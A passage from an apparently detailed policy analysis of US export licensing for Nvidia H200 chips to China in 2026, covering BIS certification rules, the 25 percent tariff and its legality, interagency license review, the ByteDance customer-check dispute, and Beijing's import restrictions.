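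IAPS doubted that BIS could detect or deter a breach. Copying weights across a network in China leaves no evidence that an American inspector could see, and inspectors cannot tell from a published model which chips trained it. Nvidia cannot switch off an H200 remotely. BIS can threaten to stop future sales, but IAPS noted that this threat would have little effect on a buyer who has already received hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule allows, but does not require, BIS to keep more of its leverage by licensing small batches and checking on each before approving the next.

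### Physical security and laboratory testing

Certification (viii) requires the exporter to describe the physical security at the site that will receive the chips, using information from the consignee. The regulation sets no standard for locks, guards or inventories. BIS can reject a plan that looks inadequate, but someone would have to visit the site to confirm that the consignee has carried it out.

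Certification (ix) is much easier to enforce. Before export, an independent laboratory must review every shipment and confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application. It may test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no Chinese owners and no financial stake in the buyer or seller. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS, which can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. An exporter that used that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

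The test would catch a faster chip sold under the H200's name. The H200's own performance was hardly in doubt, since Nvidia had published its specifications and had been selling it for more than a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that testing would verify the chips' "performance and security", and the White House called it a "security review", but the regulation does not require testers to look for security flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) cites press reports that the purpose was widely understood to be collecting the 25 percent payment.

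### Chinese companies outside China

The new policy covered only chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese-owned company that wanted H200s for a data center in Malaysia, for example, still faced a presumption of denial. So did anyone who wanted to ship the chips to China from a third country or transfer them between companies within China.

The Council on Foreign Relations saw a benefit in the limit on Chinese companies abroad, because it prevents them from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers in other countries. But the Council warned that the limit also keeps all the licensed chips inside China, where American officials have the least access to them. It added that Chinese companies could send more Chinese-made chips to data centers abroad, because they would need fewer at home.

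### How the 25 percent tariff works

The BIS rule does not mention the payment that Trump had announced. Trump imposed it separately in a proclamation of January 14, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It places a 25 percent tariff on imported chips that fall within either of two narrow bands:

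| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| First band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 |
| Second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X |

The older H100 qualifies under the BIS rule, but its memory is too slow for the tariff's first band. CNAS assumed that the government would license only chips on which it could collect the tariff. The H200 NVL's TPP of 13,364 is below the first band, but customs officials could still charge the tariff on it. The proclamation uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims for a processor, and both versions of the H200 use the same processor.

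TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia would normally have no reason to ship chips to China through the United States. Under the BIS rule, however, case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, and the laboratory test must take place in US customs territory. The chips therefore enter the United States first, where the importer pays a tariff of 25 percent of their value, or $6,750 on a chip valued at $27,000. The laboratory then tests a sample, and Nvidia exports the shipment to China.

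Importers can often reclaim the duty they paid on goods they later re-export, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out, as the National Law Review warned companies planning to re-export chips to China. Nvidia also could not avoid the tariff by testing the chips in a foreign-trade zone, where companies can hold imported goods without paying duty. Customs law treats these zones as outside US customs territory, so testing there would not satisfy the BIS rule.

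IAPS estimated that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, or about 0.13 percent of federal tax revenue. A 25 percent tariff on 900,000 chips at $30,000 each would raise that amount. The actual amount would depend on the value the importer declared, which might be lower than the price a Chinese customer paid.

### Whether the tariff is legal

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". Collecting the money when the chips arrive addresses this ban but may not be enough to comply with it. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports because they burdened exporting, but it has allowed general taxes that fell on exporters along with everyone else.

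The government can argue that the tariff is due on arrival and that some American buyers may have to pay it too. The proclamation exempts most domestic uses, including research, startups, and data centers with more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI. An established company with a smaller data center might therefore have to pay.

The opposing argument is that these chips enter the United States only because they are on their way to China. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026) adds that the detour through the United States may have weakened the government's case. An H200 that leaves from an American laboratory is clearly an article exported from an American state, while an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China arguably is not. The government may charge exporters for services it provides, but a charge based on a chip's value is hard to defend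 as the cost of a service.

Collecting the money at customs is also meant to avoid a problem in export control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars any fee "in connection with" an application for an export license. The government can argue that the tariff is a customs duty under a different law. Dong responds that it is still the price of a license, since the BIS rule sends the chips through customs, where the government collects the money. The Congressional Research Service found no court decisions on what the ban covers. Dong's reading seems more natural because the tariff took effect on the same day as the rule, and the tariff's two narrow bands match the H200 and the MI325X, which BIS named as examples.

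The different law is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that another law, on economic emergencies, does not authorize tariffs, and observed in the same decision that Section 232 does. It is less clear that Section 232 authorizes this tariff. The proclamation describes the threat as American dependence on foreign chips, yet the tariff exempts most of the imports Americans depend on. Trump had also announced the 25 percent two weeks before the commerce secretary delivered the report that is supposed to justify it. Supporters can answer that the tariff encourages companies to make chips in the United States, because chips made there and exported to China would not be subject to it.

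A court may never decide these questions, because the companies that pay the tariff have little reason to sue. If Nvidia won, the government could refuse its licenses. Dong names others who might have standing, the legal right to sue, including American cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, AI developers that compete with Chinese ones, and states that tax Nvidia's income. Most of these companies would be harmed by the licenses, not the tariff, so they would have to persuade a court that the government would not have issued the licenses without the payment. Trump's description of the arrangement as a bargain would help them. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that the payment was illegal, but they asked the court only for access to company records.

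## The State Department's push for tougher conditions in January and February 2026

The January rule allowed case-by-case review of applications to sell the H200 in China. The departments of State, Defense and Energy examine the applications along with BIS. By early February, according to the *Financial Times*, the Commerce Department had finished its analysis and State was pressing for tougher restrictions.

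### How the departments review a license

The legal basis for the State Department's involvement is Executive Order 12981, which President Bill Clinton signed in December 1995 (*Administration of Export Controls*, 1995). It gives State, Defense and Energy the authority to review any export license application that Commerce receives. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress added a non-binding statement that licensing should be consistent with the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* sets out the detailed procedure.

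BIS first registers the application. Within nine days it checks the paperwork and either decides the case or sends the file, with its own analysis, to the other departments. They have 10 days to say what information is missing and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If a department has not answered after 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection, so State could not have held up the H200 by ignoring the file.

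In a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, a former Commerce official described how departments agree on license conditions. Commerce typically circulates the pending license with its proposed conditions. Once the departments agree, Commerce may send the conditions to the applicant, in effect asking whether the company can accept them. If the applicant suggests changes, those go back to the departments for approval. A request from Nvidia to soften a condition therefore goes back to the officials who wanted that condition.

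If the departments disagree, the case moves up through three committees and can end with the president:

| Step | Who decides or acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | A Senate-confirmed official of the dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
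| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote, at assistant-secretary level | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | The head of the dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of the department heads | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the president | The head of the dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the limit within which the government must resolve an application or refer it to the president. But the count can stop, for example, while officials check a foreign buyer's identity or ask a foreign government for assurances, or if the applicant agrees to a delay while it considers proposed conditions. A negotiation over conditions can therefore last well beyond 90 days without anyone missing a deadline. The executive order also gives exporters no rights they can enforce in court.

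State has one vote on each of the two upper committees. The order lists five voting members, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency closed in 1999 and State took over its work, leaving Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. If State voted alone, it would lose three to one. With one ally it could produce a tie, and the order has no rule for breaking ties.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials from all four departments for *Export Controls* (2025). Defense officials named seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. They discovered this only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five. It said that in three cases the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and in the other two they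 did not apply to the transaction. Officials from the reviewing departments also told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute procedure, which would give them more information about the application.

Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation that it consult the other departments before changing their conditions. Still, this history may have influenced State's approach to the H200. The January rule relies largely on the exporter's own assurances, and a condition that merely repeated one of them would be the kind BIS had been deleting, so State had a reason to ask for something more specific than the rule.

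### What the Financial Times reported

The *Financial Times* reported on February 3, nearly two months after Trump's announcement, that H200 sales were waiting on a national security review. It cited people familiar with the discussions. The State Department wanted restrictions that would make it harder for China to use the chips in ways that undermined American security. Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether they would get licenses and on what conditions.

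Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither State nor Nvidia immediately responded to a request for comment (Tanna and Mishra, 2026, *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*). The account of State's position therefore rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. Other statements support the general picture. Huang had said the week before that the license was being finalized. On the day the newspaper's report appeared, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that her company was also waiting for licenses, for its MI325X, according to *Trump Approved Nvidia's H200 China Chip Sales* (Sen, 2026). Because AMD was also affected, a quarrel between Nvidia and the government cannot fully explain the delay.

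News reports did not give the text of State's proposals or say whether the department wanted smaller quantities, fewer eligible buyers, closer monitoring of remote users, inspections, or some combination of these. They also did not give the positions of Defense and Energy, whose support State needed to win a vote. The terms drafted for ByteDance included stricter customer checks than the rule, but the reports about those terms did not say which department had asked for the checks.

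In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish license information that BIS would normally keep confidential. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), lists requests for 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000. The approvals covered Nvidia and AMD chips and ran from December 2025 through May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These totals show that State did not prevent large approvals, but they do not show whether it got the conditions it wanted, and the announcement does not mention its proposals.

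### Why State would ask for conditions

The State Department was unlikely to stop the sales by opposing them outright. BIS had replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters that supplied the nine certifications, which removed the easiest regulatory ground for refusing a license. State would have needed another ground, such as doubts about a particular buyer. If it then lost in the committees, Secretary of State Marco Rubio would have had to write to Trump and ask him to block sales that Trump himself had announced and discussed with Xi.

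By asking for conditions, State avoided that confrontation. Trump had promised sales to "approved customers" and had mentioned national security, so State could present its demands as a way of carrying out the policy. It also had less to prove, because the regulations require a department to give legal grounds for recommending denial but do not clearly require them for recommending approval with conditions.

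A license with conditions also gives American officials a way to obtain information and commitments from companies in China over which they otherwise have little authority, at least while those companies want more chips. The exporter must tell the buyer and the end users about the conditions that apply to them, and BIS can revoke the license without notice. If BIS refuses a license, the Chinese company has no obligations to the American government and may rent similar chips from a cloud provider abroad.

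Conditions could also fill gaps in the January rule. They could require a new list of remote users every month, set a minimum security standard for the buyer's site, or hold developers that train models only on their own chips to the limits on passing on model weights. State is not known to have demanded any of these, but a department could ask for much more than the rule contained without disputing Trump's decision to allow sales.

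Strict conditions could also have the same effect as a refusal. A Chinese cloud company might be unable to give its customer list to a foreign government, or unwilling to guarantee how customers would use their models, so it could not use a license that required either. Trump's promise would formally stand and BIS would have issued the license, but no chips would ship. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether State wanted that result or merely thought the safeguard was worth the lost sale.

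### Ordinary security review or resistance to the policy

The regulations' time limits are part of the case for calling this an ordinary review rather than the longer delay that Reuters's word "limbo" suggests. How late State was on February 3, if at all, depends on when BIS registered the applications. If BIS registered them on January 15, when the rule took effect, February 3 was day 19, and the other departments had until February 23 to make their recommendations. The 90-day limit would have fallen on April 15, not counting any pauses. If BIS registered them as early as December 8, the day of Trump's announcement, February 3 was day 57. The departments' deadline would have passed, but a dispute could still have been within the time allowed for a first appeal. The 90-day limit would then have fallen on March 8, again not counting pauses.

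State also had genuine problems to examine. Tang and Tran considered the license requirements difficult to audit and enforce in China, and restricted organizations were already turning to cloud services to get around controls on physical chips. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, raised the risk of smuggling in January. He pointed out that the Justice Department had just broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). McGuire told the *Financial Times* that the department's concerns reflected "real and significant" risks. He was a critic of the sales, but also a former State Department official who knew the licensing system firsthand.

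Later evidence suggests that closer scrutiny of the companies would have been justified. In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Commerce had approved New Matrix, a 17-month-old company, to assemble H200s into servers, though its listed Beijing address was an empty office. Corporate records connected two of its main owners to Wise Road, an investment firm that Commerce had blacklisted in 2024. New Matrix was the second approved handler without a visible presence at its address, according to the summary in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. These were reporters' findings rather than a government determination, and they do not show whether State had objected to either company. But they make it harder to dismiss a demand for tighter checks as a pretext.

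Slow licensing was also common for other exports to China. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a survey by the US-China Business Council in which many member companies complained of long delays. The council represents exporters, so its members had an interest in faster approvals. Understaffing is a plausible explanation for the delays. According to GAO, BIS processed 53 percent more applications in 2023 than in 2013, while the number of positions in the office that handles them hardly changed. However, a staff shortage at BIS can't explain the H200 delay if Commerce had already finished its work.

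That disagreement is the first evidence of resistance. BIS had presented its nine certifications as the security requirements for these sales, and within weeks State wanted more. At Commerce, by contrast, Under Secretary Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The two departments evidently differed on how much risk was acceptable. An official who thought the sales were a mistake, but knew that Trump would not cancel them, would have had good reason to argue for strict conditions.

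But a cautious official who accepted the sales could have made the same demands. GAO found that the reviewing departments often add conditions to licenses involving China and consider those conditions critical to national security. State's request for conditions is therefore weak evidence of its motive. The evidence would be much stronger if State had kept adding demands after Commerce met the earlier ones, or had refused to name any terms it would accept, but the published accounts report neither.

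The ByteDance license suggests that State was willing to let at least one of China's largest AI companies buy H200s, rather than block sales completely. About two weeks before Reuters reported that Nvidia had not accepted the terms, the government had told Nvidia that it would approve the license. If officials followed the usual sequence that the former Commerce official described, State had agreed to those terms before Nvidia saw them, and Nvidia and its customer then had to decide whether they could meet them.

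## Nvidia's dispute over customer checks on the ByteDance license

On February 4, a day after the *Financial Times* described the State Department's push for tougher restrictions, Reuters reported that the government had already offered to approve one H200 license, for sales to ByteDance. Officials had told Nvidia about the offer roughly two weeks earlier, according to *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump* (Freifeld, 2026). But Nvidia had not accepted the Know Your Customer (KYC) requirement "as now drafted", among other conditions. The requirement was meant to keep China's military from using the chips.

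That dates the offer to around January 21, about a week after the BIS rule took effect. The reviewing departments normally have 30 days to make recommendations, so they either worked very fast or had received the application before the rule existed.

A single unnamed source gave the details about ByteDance. Two others confirmed only that Nvidia was negotiating over licenses for Chinese customers in general. Reuters did not say whether the main source worked for the government, but the story suited the administration because it made Nvidia look responsible for the delay.

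### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia described itself as an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to comply. "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own," its spokesperson said. Formally it could, because the applicant agrees to conditions or asks for changes. But Nvidia would gain nothing by accepting a condition that ByteDance refused to carry out. It would also have to vouch for security measures that only its Chinese customer could see, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* calls "certification risk".

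Sworn testimony in December 2026 from Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, supports the claim that Nvidia was an intermediary. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarizes it. Teter said that around early 2026 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave him draft security conditions for H200 sales. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which sent back edits. He combined their edits into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US agencies.

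The committee's Republican leaders said this let Chinese military companies help write American security conditions. The Commerce Department replied that licensing officials always discuss proposed conditions with applicants, according to *媒体：阿里、字节曾向美方提供英伟达芯片销华条件修改意见* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such discussions are normal, but inviting an applicant to argue its customers' case to the other agencies goes further than the usual procedure, at least as a former Commerce official had described it to Reuters.

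"Although KYC is important, KYC is not the issue," Nvidia's spokesperson also said, adding that conditions had to be "commercially practical" or the market would continue to move to foreign suppliers. Nvidia seems more likely to have meant that it had no objection to customer checks in general, only to the government's version of them. This fits both the phrase "as now drafted" and the complaint about practicality. Nvidia may instead have meant that the obstacle was one of the "other conditions", which the Reuters report did not name. That would contradict Reuters' source.

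### What the draft may have added to the rule

The published rule calls for a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and a list of its intended remote users. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the application should also state that the receiving site will "manage and limit" the computing power it rents out. But BIS set no minimum standard for customer checks and did not say what a cloud company must do when it finds a suspicious customer.

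It is reasonable to infer that the draft license was stricter than the rule, although Reuters did not publish its wording. Nvidia had to meet the rule's requirements to qualify for case-by-case review, so it had little reason to resist a license that only repeated them. Teter also told Kessler that Chinese customers might object to how extensive the proposals were, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026).

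But Nvidia might have objected even if officials had only made the buyer's own description of its procedures binding. Having procedures written into the license is riskier than describing them in an application, because any lapse could become a violation.

Nextgov reported that Representative Brian Mast had defended the rule at a January hearing by pointing to its "very specific controls" on remote access. If the ByteDance draft went further than those controls, the officials reviewing one of the first large applications did not think they were specific enough.

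### How the checks work for a cloud company

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where banks have to establish who is behind an account before handling their money. A company that uses all its chips itself has few outside users to check. ByteDance trains its own models, but it also rents out computing power through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, so its chips could serve many other companies.

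A strict condition would require ByteDance to identify each renter and its owners, and to check those names against American blacklists. ByteDance would then have to watch for customers who resell their access or act as a front for someone else, and report them to the US government, directly or through Nvidia. The identity check would add little work because Chinese law already requires internet companies to verify their customers' real names, but the other tasks are much harder.

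Suppose a drone software company in Chengdu asks to rent 512 H200s for 90 days. It wants to train a model that recognizes objects in aerial photographs, and it says its customers are farms. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the rental is worth about $2.2 million:

512 chips × 24 hours × 90 days × $2 ≈ $2.2 million

The drone company has a valid registration and is not on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist, but a defense electronics firm that is on the list owns 60 percent of it. A BIS rule extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones would have excluded the drone company. Under the trade truce of October 2025, however, Washington agreed to postpone that rule for a year, a pledge that Alper and Lawder (2026) mention in passing in *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*. In February 2026 the drone company would therefore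 have passed a check against the list. The cloud company would have to discover the ownership itself and decide how much it mattered. If the defense firm held its stake through a private fund, the cloud company might never find out.

The ban on military users covers listed companies and any other company whose work is intended to support military uses, so someone has to find out what the drone company sells and to whom. Public procurement notices show only some military contracts. A cloud company can see how many chips are in use, but training a model to recognize tractors looks much the same from outside as training one to recognize tanks. To tell them apart, the cloud company would have to inspect the customer's data, which few customers would tolerate.

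A month later, the drone company gives a military research institute the login details for half the chips. The cloud company may notice logins from a new city, but these could come from a branch office or a travelling employee. If the institute connects through the drone company's own network, the cloud company won't see a new location.

Even a cloud company that suspected a customer of working for the Chinese military would have trouble reporting it. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, so the company might need the Chinese government's permission to report the customer to BIS, which investigates export violations. Ending the contract quietly, or doing nothing, would be much safer.

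Cost is a smaller problem for a customer of this size. If a thorough background check costs $2,000, that is less than a tenth of a percent of the rental. But a startup that rents one server with eight chips for a day pays only $384 (8 × 24 × $2), and the same check would cost about five times as much. Checking only customers who rent more than a certain number of chips, say 64, would avoid this problem. The drone company could get around the threshold by opening 64 accounts with eight chips each. That would work well for running a finished model but badly for training a large one, because servers in separate accounts normally lack the fast connections that training needs. A threshold might therefore save a lot of money without giving up much security against military training runs.

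Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed shows that customer checks can fail even when the supplier has more freedom to ask questions. Singapore's government began investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer with facilities in Malaysia. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, neither Megaspeed's ownership structure nor its lack of revenue concerned Nvidia when it took the company on. Nvidia knew in late 2024 that the Commerce Department was checking on chips already shipped to Megaspeed, but it decided to stop selling to the company only in October 2025, after Megaspeed refused to let it into the Malaysian facilities for compliance checks. Nvidia also did not automatically tell the server makers that distribute its chips when it blocked a customer.

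These are the committee's summaries of Teter's testimony, and its chairmen openly criticized Nvidia. But if Nvidia could miss such signs in a customer, ByteDance would probably miss many more, because it would have far more customers to check and less reason to check them carefully.

### Lutnick's testimony and the State Department's position

The *Financial Times* and Reuters seem to contradict each other. Departments usually agree on conditions before the applicant sees them, so the January offer implies that the State Department had already accepted ByteDance's terms. But on February 3 the department was reportedly still pressing for tougher restrictions.

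On February 10, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee, "The license terms are very detailed." He said Commerce and State had worked them out together and "those terms Nvidia must live with". The hearing was officially about broadband (Senate Appropriations Committee, *A Review of Broadband Deployment Funding at the Department of Commerce*, 2026). Lahiri (2026), in *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls*, took Lutnick's remarks to mean that the terms were non-negotiable, but also wrote that the sale was still waiting for a national security review.

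All of these accounts could be true if the January offer was only provisional and State settled its demands in the week before Lutnick testified. State could also have accepted ByteDance's terms in January while asking for more on other licenses. Or Nvidia may have reopened the discussion. Any change the company proposes goes back to the departments, and a department that refuses to soften a condition can look as if it is demanding a new one.

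Teter's testimony fits this last explanation best. The departments were evidently still discussing conditions after Nvidia and its customers had seen a draft, because otherwise there would have been no reason to put him on the call. This also weakens the inference that State must have approved ByteDance's terms by late January. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee dates the draft only to "around early 2026" and gives no date for the call, so the order of events is uncertain.

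Kessler's reported pressure on his staff to speed up approvals is weak evidence that he was overriding State in January, because The Information placed that pressure in the months before its November article.

Lutnick was less firm about whether the terms would work. When asked if he trusted the Chinese to respect the restrictions, he deferred to Trump. According to Alper and Lawder, he said that Trump and the secretary of state managed the relationship with China and that his department acted on their instructions. He also mentioned China's use of rare earths and other critical minerals as a weapon, which suggests that he saw the chip sales as part of a wider bargain. The checks depend on Chinese companies being honest about their customers. If the secretary in charge of licensing would not vouch for them, he had good reason to want strict terms and to doubt that such terms would be enough.

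### Who had the better argument

Lutnick was right that the government sets the terms of a license, but those terms bind Nvidia only if it uses the license. Nvidia could choose not to ship the chips, and its customers could look for other suppliers.

The government's best argument was that it had the most influence over ByteDance before the first chip arrived, because American officials can do little about an H200 once it is in China. ByteDance is also large enough to employ compliance staff. Whether a condition is commercially practical is separate from whether it protects national security. Nvidia had an interest in easier terms, and its public statement did not identify any requirement that customers could not meet.

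A later remark by Teter also makes Nvidia's position look weaker. Lawmakers asked him about reports that Maginfra and New Matrix, two companies the Chinese buyers wanted involved in the sales, might be fronts for smuggling. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. If it doesn't matter who in China uses the chips, there is little point in checking ByteDance's customers. His answer suggests that Nvidia and the government disagreed about the aim of the checks as well as their cost.

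Nvidia's warning that buyers had alternatives was better supported. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent Blackwell chips from data centers abroad without a US license. BIS then issued a rule to close that gap. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* that the rule would affect chips ByteDance was renting in Norway and Iceland. So in February, officials wanted ByteDance to accept demanding checks on an older chip while the law still let Chinese companies rent a better one overseas.

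Some buyers also turned to smugglers. Lahiri writes that black-market servers with eight H200s were selling at a 50 percent premium. These sales undercut Nvidia's warning about foreign competitors, because customers who pay that much extra for its chips are not eager to switch to Huawei. But they support the broader complaint about impractical conditions, since smuggled servers come with no checks on who uses them.

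The government had good reason to want stricter checks than the rule required, but checking every remote customer would probably have cost a lot and still missed a well-disguised front company. Officials could instead have limited the chips to ByteDance's own work, or to a short list of outside customers approved in advance. Either condition would have been easier to audit, though neither would have kept the army from using models that ByteDance published.

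It isn't clear which side conceded. By mid-May ByteDance was among about ten companies that Washington had cleared to buy H200s, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. In December Commerce described the final conditions as detailed and strict. The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026) says it is unclear whether the department adopted the Chinese companies' edits.

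Even with Nvidia's agreement, deliveries could not have started in February without Beijing's permission. Beijing had given ByteDance only preliminary approval and was still working out its own conditions.

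## Beijing's import limits and the missing Chinese orders in January and February 2026

On December 10, two days after Trump's announcement, Chinese officials called Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies to emergency meetings and asked them to assess how many H200s they needed, The Information reported. The officials promised a decision once they had compiled the answers.

According to Reuters, the meetings also covered a proposal to require companies buying H200s to buy chips from Huawei or another Chinese maker as well. Officials were still discussing it at the end of January.

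### Why companies wanted the chip and officials hesitated

The companies wanted the H200 mainly for training. Reuters' sources said that no Chinese chip could match it for training and that Chinese chips were better suited to inference. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners, put the H200's computing performance at two to three times that of the best Chinese chip. IFP's comparison of rated speeds put the H200 only 32 percent ahead of Huawei's 910C. Chiou may have been allowing for performance in practice, as DeepSeek's researchers had found that the 910C performed well below its rating.

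The H200's price was also attractive to buyers who wanted to train models. Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, against 1.2 million for the old H20 module, according to Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order as China* (2025). These buyers would get 6.7 times the processing performance for 25 percent more money. For inference limited by memory bandwidth, the H200 was no better value than the H20.

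The Chinese government had reasons to be wary of the H200, even though it was a good bargain. Washington had cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025 and could do the same with the H200 after Chinese companies had built their training around it. Nvidia's absence had also helped its Chinese competitors Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller chipmaker, and both planned to increase production sharply, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). But keeping the H200 out would hold back the Chinese companies competing with OpenAI, because domestic factories couldn't meet their demand for chips.

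*China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (The Decoder, 2026) cites The Information's sources as saying that Chinese officials saw American chips as a stopgap until Chinese makers caught up. Tying purchases of Nvidia chips to purchases of Chinese ones fits that view, because it lets AI companies train on Nvidia's chips while guaranteeing Huawei some customers.

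In early January, Chinese officials also planned, for security reasons, to keep the H200 out of the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026). Washington wanted to keep the chips away from China's military too, but out of concern that they would strengthen it.

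### The instruction to customs agents

Beijing first restricted buyers in early January, when officials asked some companies to pause their H200 orders. The officials wanted to prevent stockpiling while they decided how many Chinese chips each company would have to buy.

A much tougher order followed within a week. Customs authorities told customs agents that H200s were not permitted to enter China, Reuters reported. On January 13, the day BIS released its rule in Washington, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. One person said the officials' language was so harsh that it was "basically a ban for now", but that this might change. Officials did not give reasons, say how long the measures would last or define "necessary", though they were discussing exemptions for universities and research.

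The Decoder described the vagueness as probably intentional, since it would let Beijing loosen the limits if Chinese AI models fell behind. On January 15, Nikkei Asia reported that the government was drafting rules on the total volume of advanced foreign chips that companies could buy, according to Reuters' *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). Such rules would allow some H200 sales, so that week's measures may have been meant to hold the chips back until the rules were ready.

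Some analysts saw a bargaining tactic instead. Trump was due to visit Beijing in April, and Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters that Beijing was testing what bigger concessions it could get on technology controls. McGuire agreed that Beijing thought it had leverage because it believed Washington was desperate to sell. The timing fits a bargaining tactic and an unfinished import policy equally well. But a bargaining tactic wouldn't require working out a ratio of Chinese chips to American ones, and Beijing started approving purchases within two weeks without any obvious concession in return. Protecting domestic chipmakers therefore seems the better explanation, although officials may have welcomed the leverage.

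The order had effects outside China. Suppliers of H200 parts stopped production, according to a *Financial Times* story relayed in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (2026). Customs officials were holding H200s at the border and buyers were considering the black market, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Nvidia is not known to have had a usable US license in January, so any chips at the border had probably come through unofficial channels.

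### The preliminary approvals

By January 23, regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare orders and discuss how many chips they needed. Advisor Perspectives, which carried Bloomberg's report, added that Beijing would make buying some Chinese chips a condition but had not set a number.

Five days later, four people told Reuters that the three companies could buy more than 400,000 H200s in total and that others were queuing for later approvals (Reuters' *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*). That slightly exceeded the CNAS estimate of China's entire AI chip output for 2026, measured in H200 equivalents. At $27,000 a chip, the purchase would have cost about $10.8 billion.

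DeepSeek received a similar approval at the end of the month. Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidias H200 chips* reports that the industry and commerce ministries had agreed to the purchases by all four companies, but the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, was still deciding what conditions the companies would have to meet.

One report did give a number. On January 29 MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) described a fixed ratio between Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones. If that meant 70 Nvidia chips for every 30 Chinese chips, buyers of 400,000 H200s would have needed about 171,000 Chinese chips:

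400,000 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 171,000

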